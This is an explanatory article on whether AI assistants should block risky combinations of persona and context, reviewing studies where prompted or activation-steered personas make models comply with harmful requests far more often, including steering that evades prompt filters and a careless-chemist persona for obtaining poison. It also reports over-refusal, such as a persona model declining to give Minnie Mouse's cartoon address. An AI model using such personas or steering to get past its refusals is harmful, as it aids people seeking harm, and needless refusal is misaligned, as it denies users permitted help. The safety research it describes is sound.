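# Should AI assistants block risky combinations of persona and context?

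## What can users customise, and what makes a combination high-risk?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and carry out tasks using a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The provider, the company that offers the assistant, gives it a default manner, which most providers let users change. Users can ask for a drier tone, assign the assistant a job such as tutor or therapist, or write a fictional character for it to play. A persona is the character that an assistant adopts on such instructions, including its traits, its role and often a backstory.

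Most personas are unremarkable, but some become risky in certain contexts. A manner that helps with one task can do harm in another, and some characters that most adults enjoy are unsuitable for a child in distress. Whether providers should block such combinations depends first on how much users can customise, and on what "dangerous" means when the persona and the context each look harmless alone.

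### From menus to whole characters

The shallowest form of customisation is choosing a style from a menu. In September 2026 OpenAI offered ChatGPT users a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Candid gives direct feedback with encouragement, while Cynical teases. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji use. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* lists Formal, Concise and Explanatory presets, which affect the form of an answer more than its temperament. In May 2026 Anthropic also let users generate their own style from a writing sample or a description.

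OpenAI says that changing ChatGPT's personality does not change its capabilities or the safety rules it follows. The company can test this claim for each of the seven styles it created, but not for text that users write themselves.

OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) suggests using custom instructions for preferences on tone, level of detail and areas of focus, but the box takes free text, so users can enter a persona just as easily. Claude has account-wide instructions and separate instructions for each project, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. A new ChatGPT preset applies to every chat, including existing ones, but edited custom instructions apply only to future conversations. This matters for enforcement because someone who deletes a harsh persona from the settings may still encounter it in an old chat.

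Much of an assistant's memory accumulates without the user writing anything. According to a Syracuse University guide, Claude extracts details after each chat, such as the user's job and preferred format, and keeps them in a running summary. Users can also tell Claude what to remember. Memories can change the persona too. OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious replies may make the traits of a livelier preset less visible.

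Users can also package their instructions as a custom assistant and share it with others. OpenAI calls these assistants GPTs, and Google introduced a Gemini equivalent, Gems, in 2024. One GPT, "Monday", is moody, like someone who dreads the start of the week. People who use an assistant shared by someone else did not write its persona and may never have seen the instructions.

Character.AI, a platform for conversation with fictional characters, allows the deepest customisation. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters, and describes the form that creators fill in. Creators must enter a name and a greeting, and can add a tagline, a description and a definition (a longer text that can include background and sample dialogue). New characters are public by default. The greeting opens the conversation,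 so it can put the user in the middle of a scene before they type anything. Replika, an older companion app, gives each user a single companion to shape.

Access to some of this depends on age. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It also announced a system to check ages.

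### How a setting reaches the model

These settings leave the underlying program unchanged. Before every reply, the provider's software assembles one long text. It starts with the standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The model generates its reply as a continuation of this text, which grows by one exchange each turn.

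Character.AI published a library for composing prompts on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Its sample template from 2024 has slots for the character's title, description and definition, for a description of the user, and for earlier messages, some of them pinned. (Character.AI uses "persona" only for the part the user plays; here it always means the assistant's character.) *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) likewise describes the fields that a character's creator fills in as prompts that guide the platform's model to play the role.

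Developers who build on the large models set personality in the same way. OpenAI's developer guide, *Shaping your agent's personality*, recommends writing the personality into the system prompt and likens the result to ChatGPT's presets. Anthropic gives the same advice for Claude and adds that details of the character's background and quirks help the model play the role.

A persona is therefore an instruction. The mafia boss and the maths tutor on one platform are the same model given different instructions. Providers put some of their own rules in the same place. The system prompt of Claude Opus 4, for example, included lines against flattering the user. The software does not separate a persona's style from its substance. An instruction never to soften bad news applies to a confession of self-harm as well as to a weak short story, unless the model's training or another instruction restrains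 it. So OpenAI's statement that personality does not change the safety rules describes a design aim, and only tests can show how far the model meets it.

For the same reason, users can create a persona without a settings page by typing it into the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that instructions in a conversation can adjust or obscure the chosen personality. A check on the creation form alone will miss these instructions. A provider can also train a model further on examples of a character, which changes the model itself, but ordinary users of these products customise through text.

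### Trait, role and context

A persona has two parts that matter for safety, traits and roles. A trait is a disposition, such as being blunt, careless, warm or manipulative. A role is the social or professional position the assistant takes towards the user, such as doctor, teacher or romantic partner. The context surrounding the persona covers the task, the user's age and state of mind, what the assistant remembers, and the tools it can use.

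*"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, defines personality as the system's human-like traits or character, and personalisation as its adaptation to an individual user's preferences, behaviour, history or context. Under these definitions, traits and roles are part of personality, while memory is a form of personalisation and belongs to the context. The two can aggravate each other. A companion that recalls intimate details can mislead users into thinking it understands and cares for them, and a companion that expresses sadness when the user holds back draws out more details to recall. The think tank argues this from design features and offers no measurements, but its argument explains why a persona that seemed safe in a first conversation may not stay safe over months. The think tank also expects personality and personalisation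 to become harder to separate as companion services generate characters to match new users' social media activity.

A writing editor with the trait "brutally honest" might tell a novelist that the first ten pages of a chapter are dull. This may sting, but the novelist asked for it, and plenty of writers pay for such feedback. ChatGPT's Candid preset offers a gentler version of this trait.

The trait "brutally honest" becomes dangerous when it is given to an eating-disorder counsellor. If a user describes what she ate today and asks whether it was too much, a blunt verdict on her food or her body can become a reason for her to eat less. Many people would find the same counsellor useful with a different temperament. A good counsellor may still have to tell a patient frankly that she is in medical danger, but "brutally honest" does not distinguish between that warning and a remark about her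 weight.

The same persona is riskier if the user is 15. A 15-year-old may give more weight to an apparent expert, may have no other adult involved, and is at an age when eating disorders often begin. A provider that checks only the persona cannot detect this added risk.

A high-risk combination is a trait, role and context that together have an unacceptable expected harm, although some or all of them would be allowable alone. Expected harm is the sum of each bad outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, so a small chance of a death can outweigh a large chance of hurt feelings. Someone has to judge how much expected harm is acceptable, and people who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about that limit.

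The definition excludes personas that are harmful in any context. Kieserman and colleagues reported a Character.AI bot described as a "pedophile", but it was still there several months later. No change of task or audience would make such a character suitable for general release, and an ordinary ban covers it. The brutally honest counsellor differs because its harm depends on the role and the task, both of which a provider can often read in the persona's text. A persona with nothing wrong in it is a harder case when the user is vulnerable. A warm companion that agrees readily is pleasant for most people, but if a user has begun to believe that he is a prophet, its agreement can reinforce the delusion. The Future of Privacy Forum lists this risk among the effects of flattering systems. A rule for that case has to rely on evidence about the user, which the provider may lack or have no good reason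 to collect.

### Harm to the user and harm through the user

In all these examples the person at risk is the user, but personas can also endanger other people. A user who wants to hurt someone might create a persona of a careless chemist who never mentions safety and then ask for a poison, hoping that the model will stay in character where it would otherwise refuse. Impersonation also harms third parties, because a bot that mimics a real person can lead users to attribute its statements to that person.

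The two directions need different defences. A user who wants the poison will reword the persona until something gets through, so a list of forbidden phrases gives weak protection. The patient talking to a harsh counsellor is usually not trying to get around safeguards, although a teenager may well lie about her age, so a warning or a gentler default may be enough. Researchers can test for dangerous instructions with a single request and answer, but testing single answers will not find emotional dependence, because it builds up over many conversations.

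### Measuring traits

People may mean different things by "brutally honest", so researchers who want to vary an assistant's traits systematically often borrow scales from psychology. The Big Five, the standard model of human personality, rates a person on openness (curiosity and a taste for novelty), conscientiousness (care and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and other negative emotions). The dark triad groups three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). Brutal honesty would probably register as low agreeableness, and it need not involve any of the dark traits. Psychologists built these scales for people, whose dispositions are fairly stable. In a prompt, "low agreeableness" is only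 another instruction, and experiments are needed to measure how much it alters a model's safety.

### Two ways to be wrong

A combination guardrail is any rule or mechanism that blocks, alters or restricts a high-risk combination. It can err by letting harm through or by stopping something harmless. Researchers commonly measure the first error by the unsafe response rate, the share of test requests that receive a harmful answer, which papers often call the attack success rate. Because it is measured on test requests, usually chosen to be difficult, this rate is not the share of real conversations that go wrong. The second error is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. Both errors need to be measured, because an assistant that refused everything would have an unsafe response rate of zero.

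Both errors occur in practice. Character.AI screens new characters with a basic keyword filter, and the "pedophile" bot got past it. Conversely, Blake and colleagues note that classifiers in an Anthropic analysis of conversations often labelled Dungeons & Dragons role-play as harmful.

Because high-risk combinations are rare, it is easy to underestimate how many harmless conversations a guardrail will affect. As a hypothetical example, 1,000 in a million conversations involve a high-risk combination, and a guardrail intervenes in 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would catch 950 dangerous conversations and miss 50, but it would also intervene in 9,990 harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the 950 were, and on whether the guardrail ended the 9,990 conversations or only softened the tone.

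## Do traits and roles change how safely a model behaves?

In 2023 Deshpande and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote more toxic text when they assigned it certain personas. Researchers have since compared personas trait by trait, using the Big Five and the dark triad. In their experiments, adding a few adjectives to the system prompt made some models several times more likely to comply with a harmful request, even though none of the adjectives referred to harm. On at least one model, however, the ranking of safe and unsafe personas changed with how the model was given the persona, which makes it harder to write a list of forbidden traits.

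### Exam scores under different traits

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, gave Big Five profiles to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three of Meta's Llama models. Their system prompt listed about ten adjectives for a trait, each preceded by "extremely", with an instruction to respond accordingly. For low conscientiousness, the adjectives included irresponsible, lazy, disorganised and negligent. The researchers then compared the models' scores on a set of multiple-choice tests with their scores under a neutral prompt.

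Scores on a 300-item personality questionnaire confirmed that the prompts had worked. GPT-4.1's conscientiousness score, for example, fell from 4.05 to about 1.1 on a five-point scale.

Low conscientiousness lowered scores the most. GPT-4.1, Llama-3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick each lost 20 to 40 percentage points on safety tests, and their general knowledge scores also dropped substantially. High extraversion lowered the same three models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, by 4.6 to 9.4 points. High neuroticism lowered Llama-3-70B's score on commonsense ethics by 10.5 points but had much less effect on GPT-4.1.

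Fitz and colleagues also tried a profile that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, designed to resemble the dark triad. With this profile, GPT-4.1 scored 26.4 points lower on commonsense ethics and Llama-3-70B 22.0 points lower, while both lost less than 3 points on general knowledge. If this pattern holds in real use, a user could not tell from the quality of ordinary answers that the model's moral judgement had worsened.

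The small loss of general knowledge is odd, because the profile includes low conscientiousness, which hurt general knowledge when used alone. Wording may be part of the reason. Fitz and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can change the scores a lot, and their robustness check supports this. When they varied the tone, the order of the adjectives and the closing instruction, and averaged the results, the gap between high and low conscientiousness was about 14 points on commonsense ethics, 13 on TruthfulQA and 4 on general knowledge. These effects are still large for a change of adjectives, but well below the main reported figures.

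Multiple-choice scores are also a poor measure of how a model behaves. A model playing a careless person may choose a wrong answer because a careless person would. The adjectives for low agreeableness include "immoral" and "dishonest", so a model that then fails an ethics exam is partly following its instructions. One of the tests, WMDP, measures knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Fitz and colleagues list the drop in WMDP scores among the losses on safety-relevant measures, but a model with less of this knowledge is, if anything, less dangerous.

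In the test that came closest to measuring behaviour, models answered a question and then had their answer challenged. Models with a low-conscientiousness persona admitted a mistake 76% of the time, compared with 29% for those with a high-conscientiousness persona, although about three quarters of the original answers were right. A user who challenges a correct answer from a low-conscientiousness persona will often get the model to abandon it.

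### Harmful requests under different personas

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested conduct more directly by sending models harmful requests and checking whether they complied. They wrote 25 personas: ten that set a single Big Five trait high or low, ten that combined several traits, four that represented the dark triad, and one that was neutral. Each persona was described in about 50 words in the system prompt. The careless one, for example, was "careless, disorganized, inefficient, negligent, impulsive, sloppy" and average in everything else.

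The roughly 380 requests came mostly from published safety tests and covered eight domains: medicine, finance and law, cybersecurity, misinformation, violence, privacy, discrimination and manipulation. A model called Llama Guard 3 classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The main experiment used four modest-sized models whose weights anyone can download.

The table gives the unsafe response rates. Its last column covers personas installed by activation steering, a different method that the next subsection explains.

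| Model | Neutral prompt | Average of 24 prompted personas | Worst prompted persona | Average of 24 steered personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 41.4% (low conscientiousness) | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 53.3% (psychopathy) | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 41.7% (narcissism) | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 48.3% (psychopathy) | 3.5% |

When personas were set by prompting, their average unsafe response rate was three to nine times the neutral rate. On the two Qwen models, every persona had a higher rate than neutral, including the kind and conscientious ones. Traits may not explain the whole gap. The neutral prompt begins by describing the model as a helpful AI assistant, whereas the sample prompts for the other personas describe it as a person. Dropping the assistant identity may itself weaken refusals, and the comparison with neutral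 cannot separate that effect from the effect of traits.

Comparisons between the personas avoid most of this problem, and there the models largely agreed. Li and colleagues ranked the personas from worst to best on each model and correlated the rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.96 between the two Qwen models and 0.71 to 0.76 for the other five pairs, which were all between models from different companies. Low conscientiousness was the worst single trait on Llama and Gemma, and second worst, just behind low agreeableness, on both Qwen models. High agreeableness ranked near the safe end on all four.

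This agreement is encouraging for a combination guardrail, because a provider could treat a persona that is dangerous on one model as suspect on another. But the traits alone do not determine how dangerous a persona is. Two of the dark triad personas, Machiavellianism and narcissism, had identical Big Five profiles and differed only in how the prompt framed them. On Llama, the unsafe response rate was 35.0% for narcissism and 23.5% for Machiavellianism. On Gemma, narcissism had the lower rate, at 39.9% compared with 51.3%.

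The persona that Li and colleagues named "Calm Authority" is conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, yet its rate on Gemma was 47.8%, close to that of the dark triad personas. Each of those traits alone gave a rate between 7% and 19%, and the first two together gave 12.3%. The jump could not be predicted from the trait scores, so a rule that screened only for dark traits would not have blocked this persona.

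The subject of the request also mattered. Across the models, cybersecurity requests drew the most unsafe answers (36.5% under prompting), followed by misinformation (32.2%) and violence (27.3%), but results varied by model. Gemma gave unsafe answers to 57.8% of misinformation requests, while Qwen3.5-9B did worst on violence. A provider that restricted a persona only for certain topics would therefore have to choose those topics separately for each model.

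Li and colleagues also added five sample exchanges that showed the character in harmless situations, as creators on Character.AI can do with sample dialogue. The average unsafe response rate fell from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama and from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma, but only slightly on the Qwen models. The examples seem to help even without a persona, since adding them alone lowered Llama's rate from 3.3% to 2.8%. All of them were benign, so the result can't be used to predict how a model would play a character whose creator writes menacing sample dialogue.

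The classifier probably makes some of these rates too high. In the violence domain, 38% of the answers it labelled unsafe were refusals. Its labels matched the majority vote of three automated judges 90.5% of the time, but that vote included its own. If the classifier makes these errors about equally often for each persona, they affect comparisons between personas less than the absolute rates.

Most of the requests are also written as if from a user who wants to do harm, so the tests provide little evidence about harm to vulnerable users. A model playing the brutally honest eating-disorder counsellor could pass all of them and still harm the person it is talking to.

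### Steering a model without a prompt

A prompt is one way to give a model a persona. A provider, or anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware, can also do it by changing the model's internal state.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every fragment of text. A trait such as conscientiousness corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these activations. To find that direction, Li and colleagues ran 200 pairs of sentences through the model. The sentences in each pair were alike except that one was conscientious and the other careless. For each pair, they subtracted the careless sentence's activations from the conscientious one's. They then averaged the 200 differences and scaled the average to a standard length. The result, *v*, points from careless to conscientious.

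Activation steering adds this direction to the activations *h* while the model writes its answer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets how strongly the model is pushed, and a negative α pushes it towards carelessness. For a persona with several traits, the researchers added the directions for each trait together. The system prompt need not mention the persona, so a filter that checks prompts would not detect it.

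On Llama-3.1-8B, steering reversed which of two personas was safer. The conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest under prompting, with an unsafe response rate of 3.8%, but steering raised its rate to 81.8%, the highest of any persona. The careless persona, the worst under prompting at 41.4%, fell to 29.5%. Li and colleagues report that the steered conscientious persona's unsafe answers were coherent and on topic, so they were not a result of the model breaking down.

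Steering does not seem to change the safety ranking of personas simply because it pushes harder than a prompt. The team had another model rate how strongly each persona showed in answers to everyday questions, and the strength used in the main experiment, α = 1, matched the prompts best. They also repeated the test on five personas at strengths from 0.25 to 2. At 0.25, steering produced fewer unsafe answers overall than prompting did, yet the ranking was still close to the reverse of the prompted one. At every strength, the conscientious persona was at least as dangerous as the careless one.

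These checks support the reversal for the personas they cover. The reversal is weaker over all 24 personas, where the rank correlation between prompting and steering on Llama was −0.37, which is not statistically significant. Steering mainly weakened the model's refusals, with 22 of the 24 steered personas giving unsafe responses more than 40% of the time. The checks on steering strength do not include a push of the same size in a random direction, which would have shown how much of the damage comes from disturbing the model at all. However, disturbance alone cannot explain the results, because the steered anxious persona's unsafe response rate stayed at 8.7%.

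Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Earlier researchers had found that refusal, too, corresponds to directions in a model's activations. On Llama, the conscientious direction points somewhat away from refusal, and the anxious direction points slightly towards it. Pushing the model towards conscientiousness therefore also pushes it a little towards compliance, perhaps because following instructions diligently conflicts with refusing them. That reason is a guess, since the measurements cover only the geometry. The overlap is small. Conscientiousness scored between −0.13 and −0.22 against refusal, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated.

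The other models reacted differently. Steering left Gemma and the larger Qwen model close to their neutral rates whatever the persona, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that those models resist it. But the steering may have been too weak, because they matched its strength to that of prompting only on Llama and used the same α = 1 on the other three models. For two still larger models, they raised α to 4 to get measurable effects. At that setting, a version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the reversal again, with unsafe response rates of 60.0% for the conscientious and agreeable persona and 9.4% for the careless one, but QwQ-32B did not.

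Feng, Zhao and colleagues (*PERSONA*, 2026) steered a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found much smaller effects. Their method resembles Li's, except that they took the activations from the model's own answers under contrasting prompts and steered at a single layer. They checked how strongly each trait showed in the answers, then sent the steered model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test. Without steering, 25.3% of the model's responses were unsafe.

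Steering towards "inventive" (high openness) raised the rate by 4.5 percentage points, "careless" by 3.8 and "outgoing" by 1.2. Two traits made the model safer. "Nervous" lowered the rate by 4.2 points, and "consistent", the opposite of "inventive", lowered it by 4.8. Feng and colleagues report no margins of error, so differences of about a point may be noise.

Their explanation is that safety training protects against openly antisocial traits but not against those that merely sound human. On a 100-point scale of trait strength, steering raised "self-interested" only from 7.7 to 12.6, and the rate of unsafe responses barely changed. It raised "careless" from 2.8 to 83.8. The explanation fits the results on Qwen2.5-7B, but other models may not resist antisocial traits in the same way. With the same method on Llama-3-8B, an "antagonistic" persona scored 4.75 out of 5 for its trait. Feng and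 colleagues conclude that anyone who deploys personality steering must add further safety constraints.

Nervousness was relatively safe in both steering studies, but their results for conscientiousness differ. Steering towards "dependable" made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B, which was already near the top of the scale for that trait, while steering Llama-3.1-8B towards high conscientiousness alone produced an unsafe response rate of 77.2%. The relative safety of nervousness did not carry over to prompts, where an anxious persona gave Llama an unsafe response rate of 31.3%, more than nine times the neutral rate.

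Users of ChatGPT or Character.AI cannot steer activations, so this evidence does not bear directly on the personas they type in, but it does matter for providers. Fitz and colleagues recommend default system prompts that encourage high conscientiousness, and a provider might reasonably consider using steering to produce the same trait. Judging by the Llama results, that could remove most of the model's refusals. A provider that uses steering for personality sliders needs to test each model with the sliders in use, because tests of prompted personas would not reveal the problem.

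### Long conversations

The experiments described so far test a persona on single questions, but people talk to characters for hours. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured how a persona's effects change over more than 100 rounds of conversation (one message and one reply each). They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and the manager Michael Scott. These characters have a social position and a backstory as well as traits, so they are more like the personas users build than a list of adjectives is. None of them is a doctor or a therapist, though, and none of the four studies measures safety under a professional role.

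The researchers generated each conversation once, cut it at ten points from the first round to the last, and attached the test questions at each cut, because running a separate long conversation for every question would have cost too much. Some conversations were interviews with the character about its life and opinions, while others consisted of practical requests from real users, such as requests for recipes and travel plans. To test safety, the researchers used XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a Python script.

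At the start, the models with a persona answered more of the harmful questions and refused more of the harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful questions, until they refused nearly as many as the models without a persona. The personas also weakened, declining in knowledge, style and consistency. By the final round, the number of word patterns that distinguished their answers from a plain assistant's had dropped by 41%. Practical conversations weakened the personas faster than interviews did.

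The fading happened even though the instruction to play the character remained in the system prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the instruction. This helps safety testers in one respect, because a test on the first message examines these personas when they are most compliant. Providers can take less comfort from the fading, because the test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, so most users would leave long before it was complete. Users who want the character back can also remind the model who it is, which never happened in the scripted conversations.

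Over-refusal increased during the interviews. After 100 rounds in character, a model was more likely to refuse harmless questions, even though its safety on harmful ones had improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff, declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address, saying that people's addresses shouldn't be given out. Without a persona, the same model explained where she lives in the cartoons. Over-refusal did not increase in this way in the practical conversations.

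### Larger and newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are less affected by assigned traits. Of the models Fitz and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 was the most sensitive to low conscientiousness, though it was fairly robust to other traits. They suggest that smarter models play a persona more faithfully. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the larger Qwen model did slightly worse than the smaller one under prompting (28.9% against 25.2%). Luz de Araujo and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models had a smaller safety gap between persona and no persona, although a gap remained even in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

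Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also gave unsafe responses when assigned personas. Li and colleagues tested ten of their personas under plain system prompts and measured unsafe response rates of 21.5% for the DeepSeek model and 23.3% for QwQ-32B. DeepSeek's reasoning was much longer than QwQ's, but DeepSeek was not clearly safer. QwQ's reasoning contained more references to safety rules and more self-corrections, which may explain why steering affected it less, but the researchers counted these references by matching phrases and treat the result as a hypothesis.

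None of these four studies tests a frontier model released in 2026. The most capable systems they test are GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash; the Qwen3.5 models are newer but small. The rates in the table therefore should not be taken as the rates for current commercial assistants, which may have better training and usually add the provider's own instructions and filters around the model. The studies also don't test ChatGPT's preset styles, which are far milder than a prompt made of extreme adjectives. They do undercut any general assumption that a persona changes only the tone. A provider that lets users write their own personas would have to show that its model keeps refusing harmful requests under them, and any large provider could use the method of Li and colleagues, which needs only a few hundred requests and two dozen personas.

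## Is the combination riskier than its parts?

Most of the experiments on traits gave a model one persona at a time and averaged the results over many kinds of request. They suggest that a careless persona is risky, but a provider could address that by restricting carelessness everywhere. A combination guardrail is needed only if a trait does more harm in some roles or contexts than in others. If brutal honesty added the same small risk to a counsellor as to a writing editor, a provider could score traits and roles separately.

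### How to measure an interaction

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. To measure an interaction, researchers need a group with neither factor, a group for each factor alone, and a group with both. The table gives invented rates of unsafe responses for a model that answers the same requests under four system prompts.

| Invented example | No role | Counsellor |
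|---|---|---|
| No trait | 2% | 4% |
| Brutally honest | 5% | 20% |

Without the role, the trait raises the rate by 3 percentage points. With the role, it raises the rate by 16. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

(20 − 4) − (5 − 2) = 13 percentage points

The combination is also riskier than the sum of its separate effects. The trait alone adds 3 points to the baseline of 2%, and the role alone adds 2. If the effects simply added up, the combination's rate would be 7%. The actual rate is 20%, which is 13 points higher.

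Risks can also multiply. In the example, the trait alone makes an unsafe answer 2.5 times as likely and the role alone makes it twice as likely, so multiplying predicts a rate of 2% × 2.5 × 2 = 10%. The combination's rate of 20% exceeds both the additive and multiplicative predictions. But a rate of 8% would be above the additive prediction and below the multiplicative one, so two careful analysts could draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Researchers can also use a multiplicative scale without discussing it, because logistic regression, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies odds. Here it would predict 9.7%.

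For a guardrail, the additive scale is usually more useful because it measures the number of harmful answers. In 1,000 requests, the invented combination would produce 200 unsafe answers, compared with 70 if the separate effects simply added up. Multiplying risks can also predict rates above 100% when one of them is already high. The psychopathic persona that Li and colleagues tested on Gemma had about five times the neutral rate of 10.7%. If it were paired with a role that tripled the risk, the predicted rate would be about 160%.

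A combination can be high-risk even if its parts don't interact. If a provider tolerates rates up to 6%, the trait and the role in the example each pass, but together they would fail even if their effects only added up to 7%. When the parts do interact, the provider can't predict the danger from tests of each part. The "Calm Authority" persona is a real example of traits interacting. Its rate on Gemma was more than twice what adding or multiplying the effects of its components would predict.

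Interactions also take more requests to detect than main effects. Suppose researchers split *N* requests equally among the four groups, and each result has a variance of σ². Each group's average then has a variance of 4σ²/*N*. The main effect of the trait compares one half of the requests with the other, so its variance is also 4σ²/*N*. The interaction combines all four group averages, so their variances add up to 16σ²/*N*. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many requests as detecting a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, it takes about sixteen times as many.

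In the invented example, with 100 independent answers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about 3 to 23 points. If the combination had a rate of 10%, the interaction would be only 3 points, and the team would need roughly 830 answers per group to reduce the margin of error to 3 points. Li and colleagues had fewer than half that many requests in total.

### Why a situation might bring out a trait

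Psychologists have reasons to expect personality and situation to interact in people. In trait activation theory, a trait is a potential that people express when the situation offers a relevant cue. An aggressive person may be pleasant at a birthday party and show the trait only when a shop refuses a refund. Tett and Burnett built a model of job performance on this idea in 2003. According to research on situational strength, personality also shows more when people are free to choose what to do than when they have clear rules to follow.

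Applied to assistants, the theory predicts that brutal honesty will do the most damage in roles that invite the assistant to judge people. A user's confession about what she ate is a strong cue for the trait, while a request for a bread recipe is barely a cue at all. But the theory describes people with lasting dispositions, whereas a prompted model has a few adjectives in its prompt and whatever it learned in training.

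Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, tested whether language models express an assigned personality differently in different contexts. They gave a model a high or low level of one Big Five trait and had it talk to a second model that had no persona. The pair made small talk, argued over a refund, decided together which artworks to save from a museum fire, or discussed something that distressed the second model's character. Another model then rated the personality that the first model displayed. The high and low versions differed more in the small talk and the museum task than in the dispute and the conversation about distress.

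These ratings fit the theory, since the same prompt had stronger effects in some settings than in others. They are mildly reassuring about the counsellor, because talking to someone in distress seems to mute the traits. But simple word counts from the same conversations hardly vary between settings. In all four, agreeable versions scored about 10.3 for positive-emotion words and disagreeable ones about 4.6. The model that rated the personalities was also given the setting, which may have biased its ratings. And a muted trait can still do harm, because a single blunt remark about weight may be enough.

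Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, report that traits carry over from one situation to the next. They strengthened or weakened internal features linked to each Big Five trait in a small model, and its advice shifted in the expected direction across varied everyday situations. But their score is an average, so a trait that strongly affected the advice in a few situations and barely affected it in the rest could produce the same result.

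In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the idea about freedom to choose more directly, using a simulated hospital. They had seven AI agents discuss 20 published cases of a spinal condition, as a surgical department would. They kept the case reports the same in every run and changed only the personas of the agent chairing the meeting and its deputy. An autocratic chair chose to operate immediately in 93% of runs, an avoidant chair in 2%, and a chair without a persona in 57%.

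If personality shows most in ambiguous situations, these personas should matter most in borderline cases. The autocratic persona raised the rate of immediate surgery by 44 points in borderline cases and by 28 points in clear ones, which Bai and colleagues count as partial support. But the rate could have risen by at most 44 points in borderline cases, where it reached 100%, and by at most 33 in clear ones. The avoidant persona had a larger effect in clear cases, lowering the rate by 67 points, compared with 50 in borderline ones. Each group contained only six cases, and Bai and colleagues label the comparison exploratory.

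The experiment also assigned personas only to the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy. The resident, who only reports the case, never received the autocratic persona, so the results cannot show how much of the effect depends on combining a domineering trait with a position of authority.

### An emergency doctor in primary care

The clearest reversal comes from professional roles. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave medical models the same roles in urgent and routine cases and checked the answers against clinical reference labels. They tested four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medical reasoning, and Google's MedGemma-27B. One sentence in the system prompt assigned the model the role of emergency department physician, emergency nurse or helpful assistant, and a further condition used no persona.

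The models had to decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The urgent set contained 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke. The routine set contained 201 milder cases.

In the urgent set, the emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In the routine set, the same roles lowered accuracy by about 10 points and worsened calibration. The paper's summary describes the gains and losses as comparable, but in its detailed results the losses are about half the gains. Some of the smaller models also became less consistent in routine cases, where their written answers less often matched the option they assigned the highest probability.

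Taken at face value, a gain of 20 points in one setting and a loss of 10 in the other make an interaction of about 30 points. Because the effect changes direction, switching from an additive to a multiplicative scale cannot remove the interaction. A provider that tested the physician persona only on emergencies would conclude that it improves the model.

The statistical evidence for this pattern is limited because Abdullahi and colleagues compared each persona with the baseline within each setting but reported no test of whether the effect differs between settings. A significant gain in one setting and a significant loss in another make a difference likely but do not show how large it is, and the 20-point figure is the top of a range across models. The two sets of cases also come from different sources, so they may differ in more than urgency.

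The role may even have the same effect in both settings. Medical roles made the models choose emergency care more often, by 21 percentage points in one model. That choice is probably right for people with a suspected stroke and usually wrong for people with routine complaints. If the persona lowers the threshold for sending patients to hospital everywhere, the harm still depends on the combination of persona and setting, but a provider that knew about the lower threshold could predict where it would occur.

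Lower accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean lower safety. Sending a patient with a cold to the emergency department wastes time and money, while keeping a stroke patient at home can kill them. Abdullahi and colleagues say that neither kind of error is always preferable. If most of the additional errors in primary care were needless referrals, the emergency physician would be a poor persona for that setting but not an especially dangerous one.

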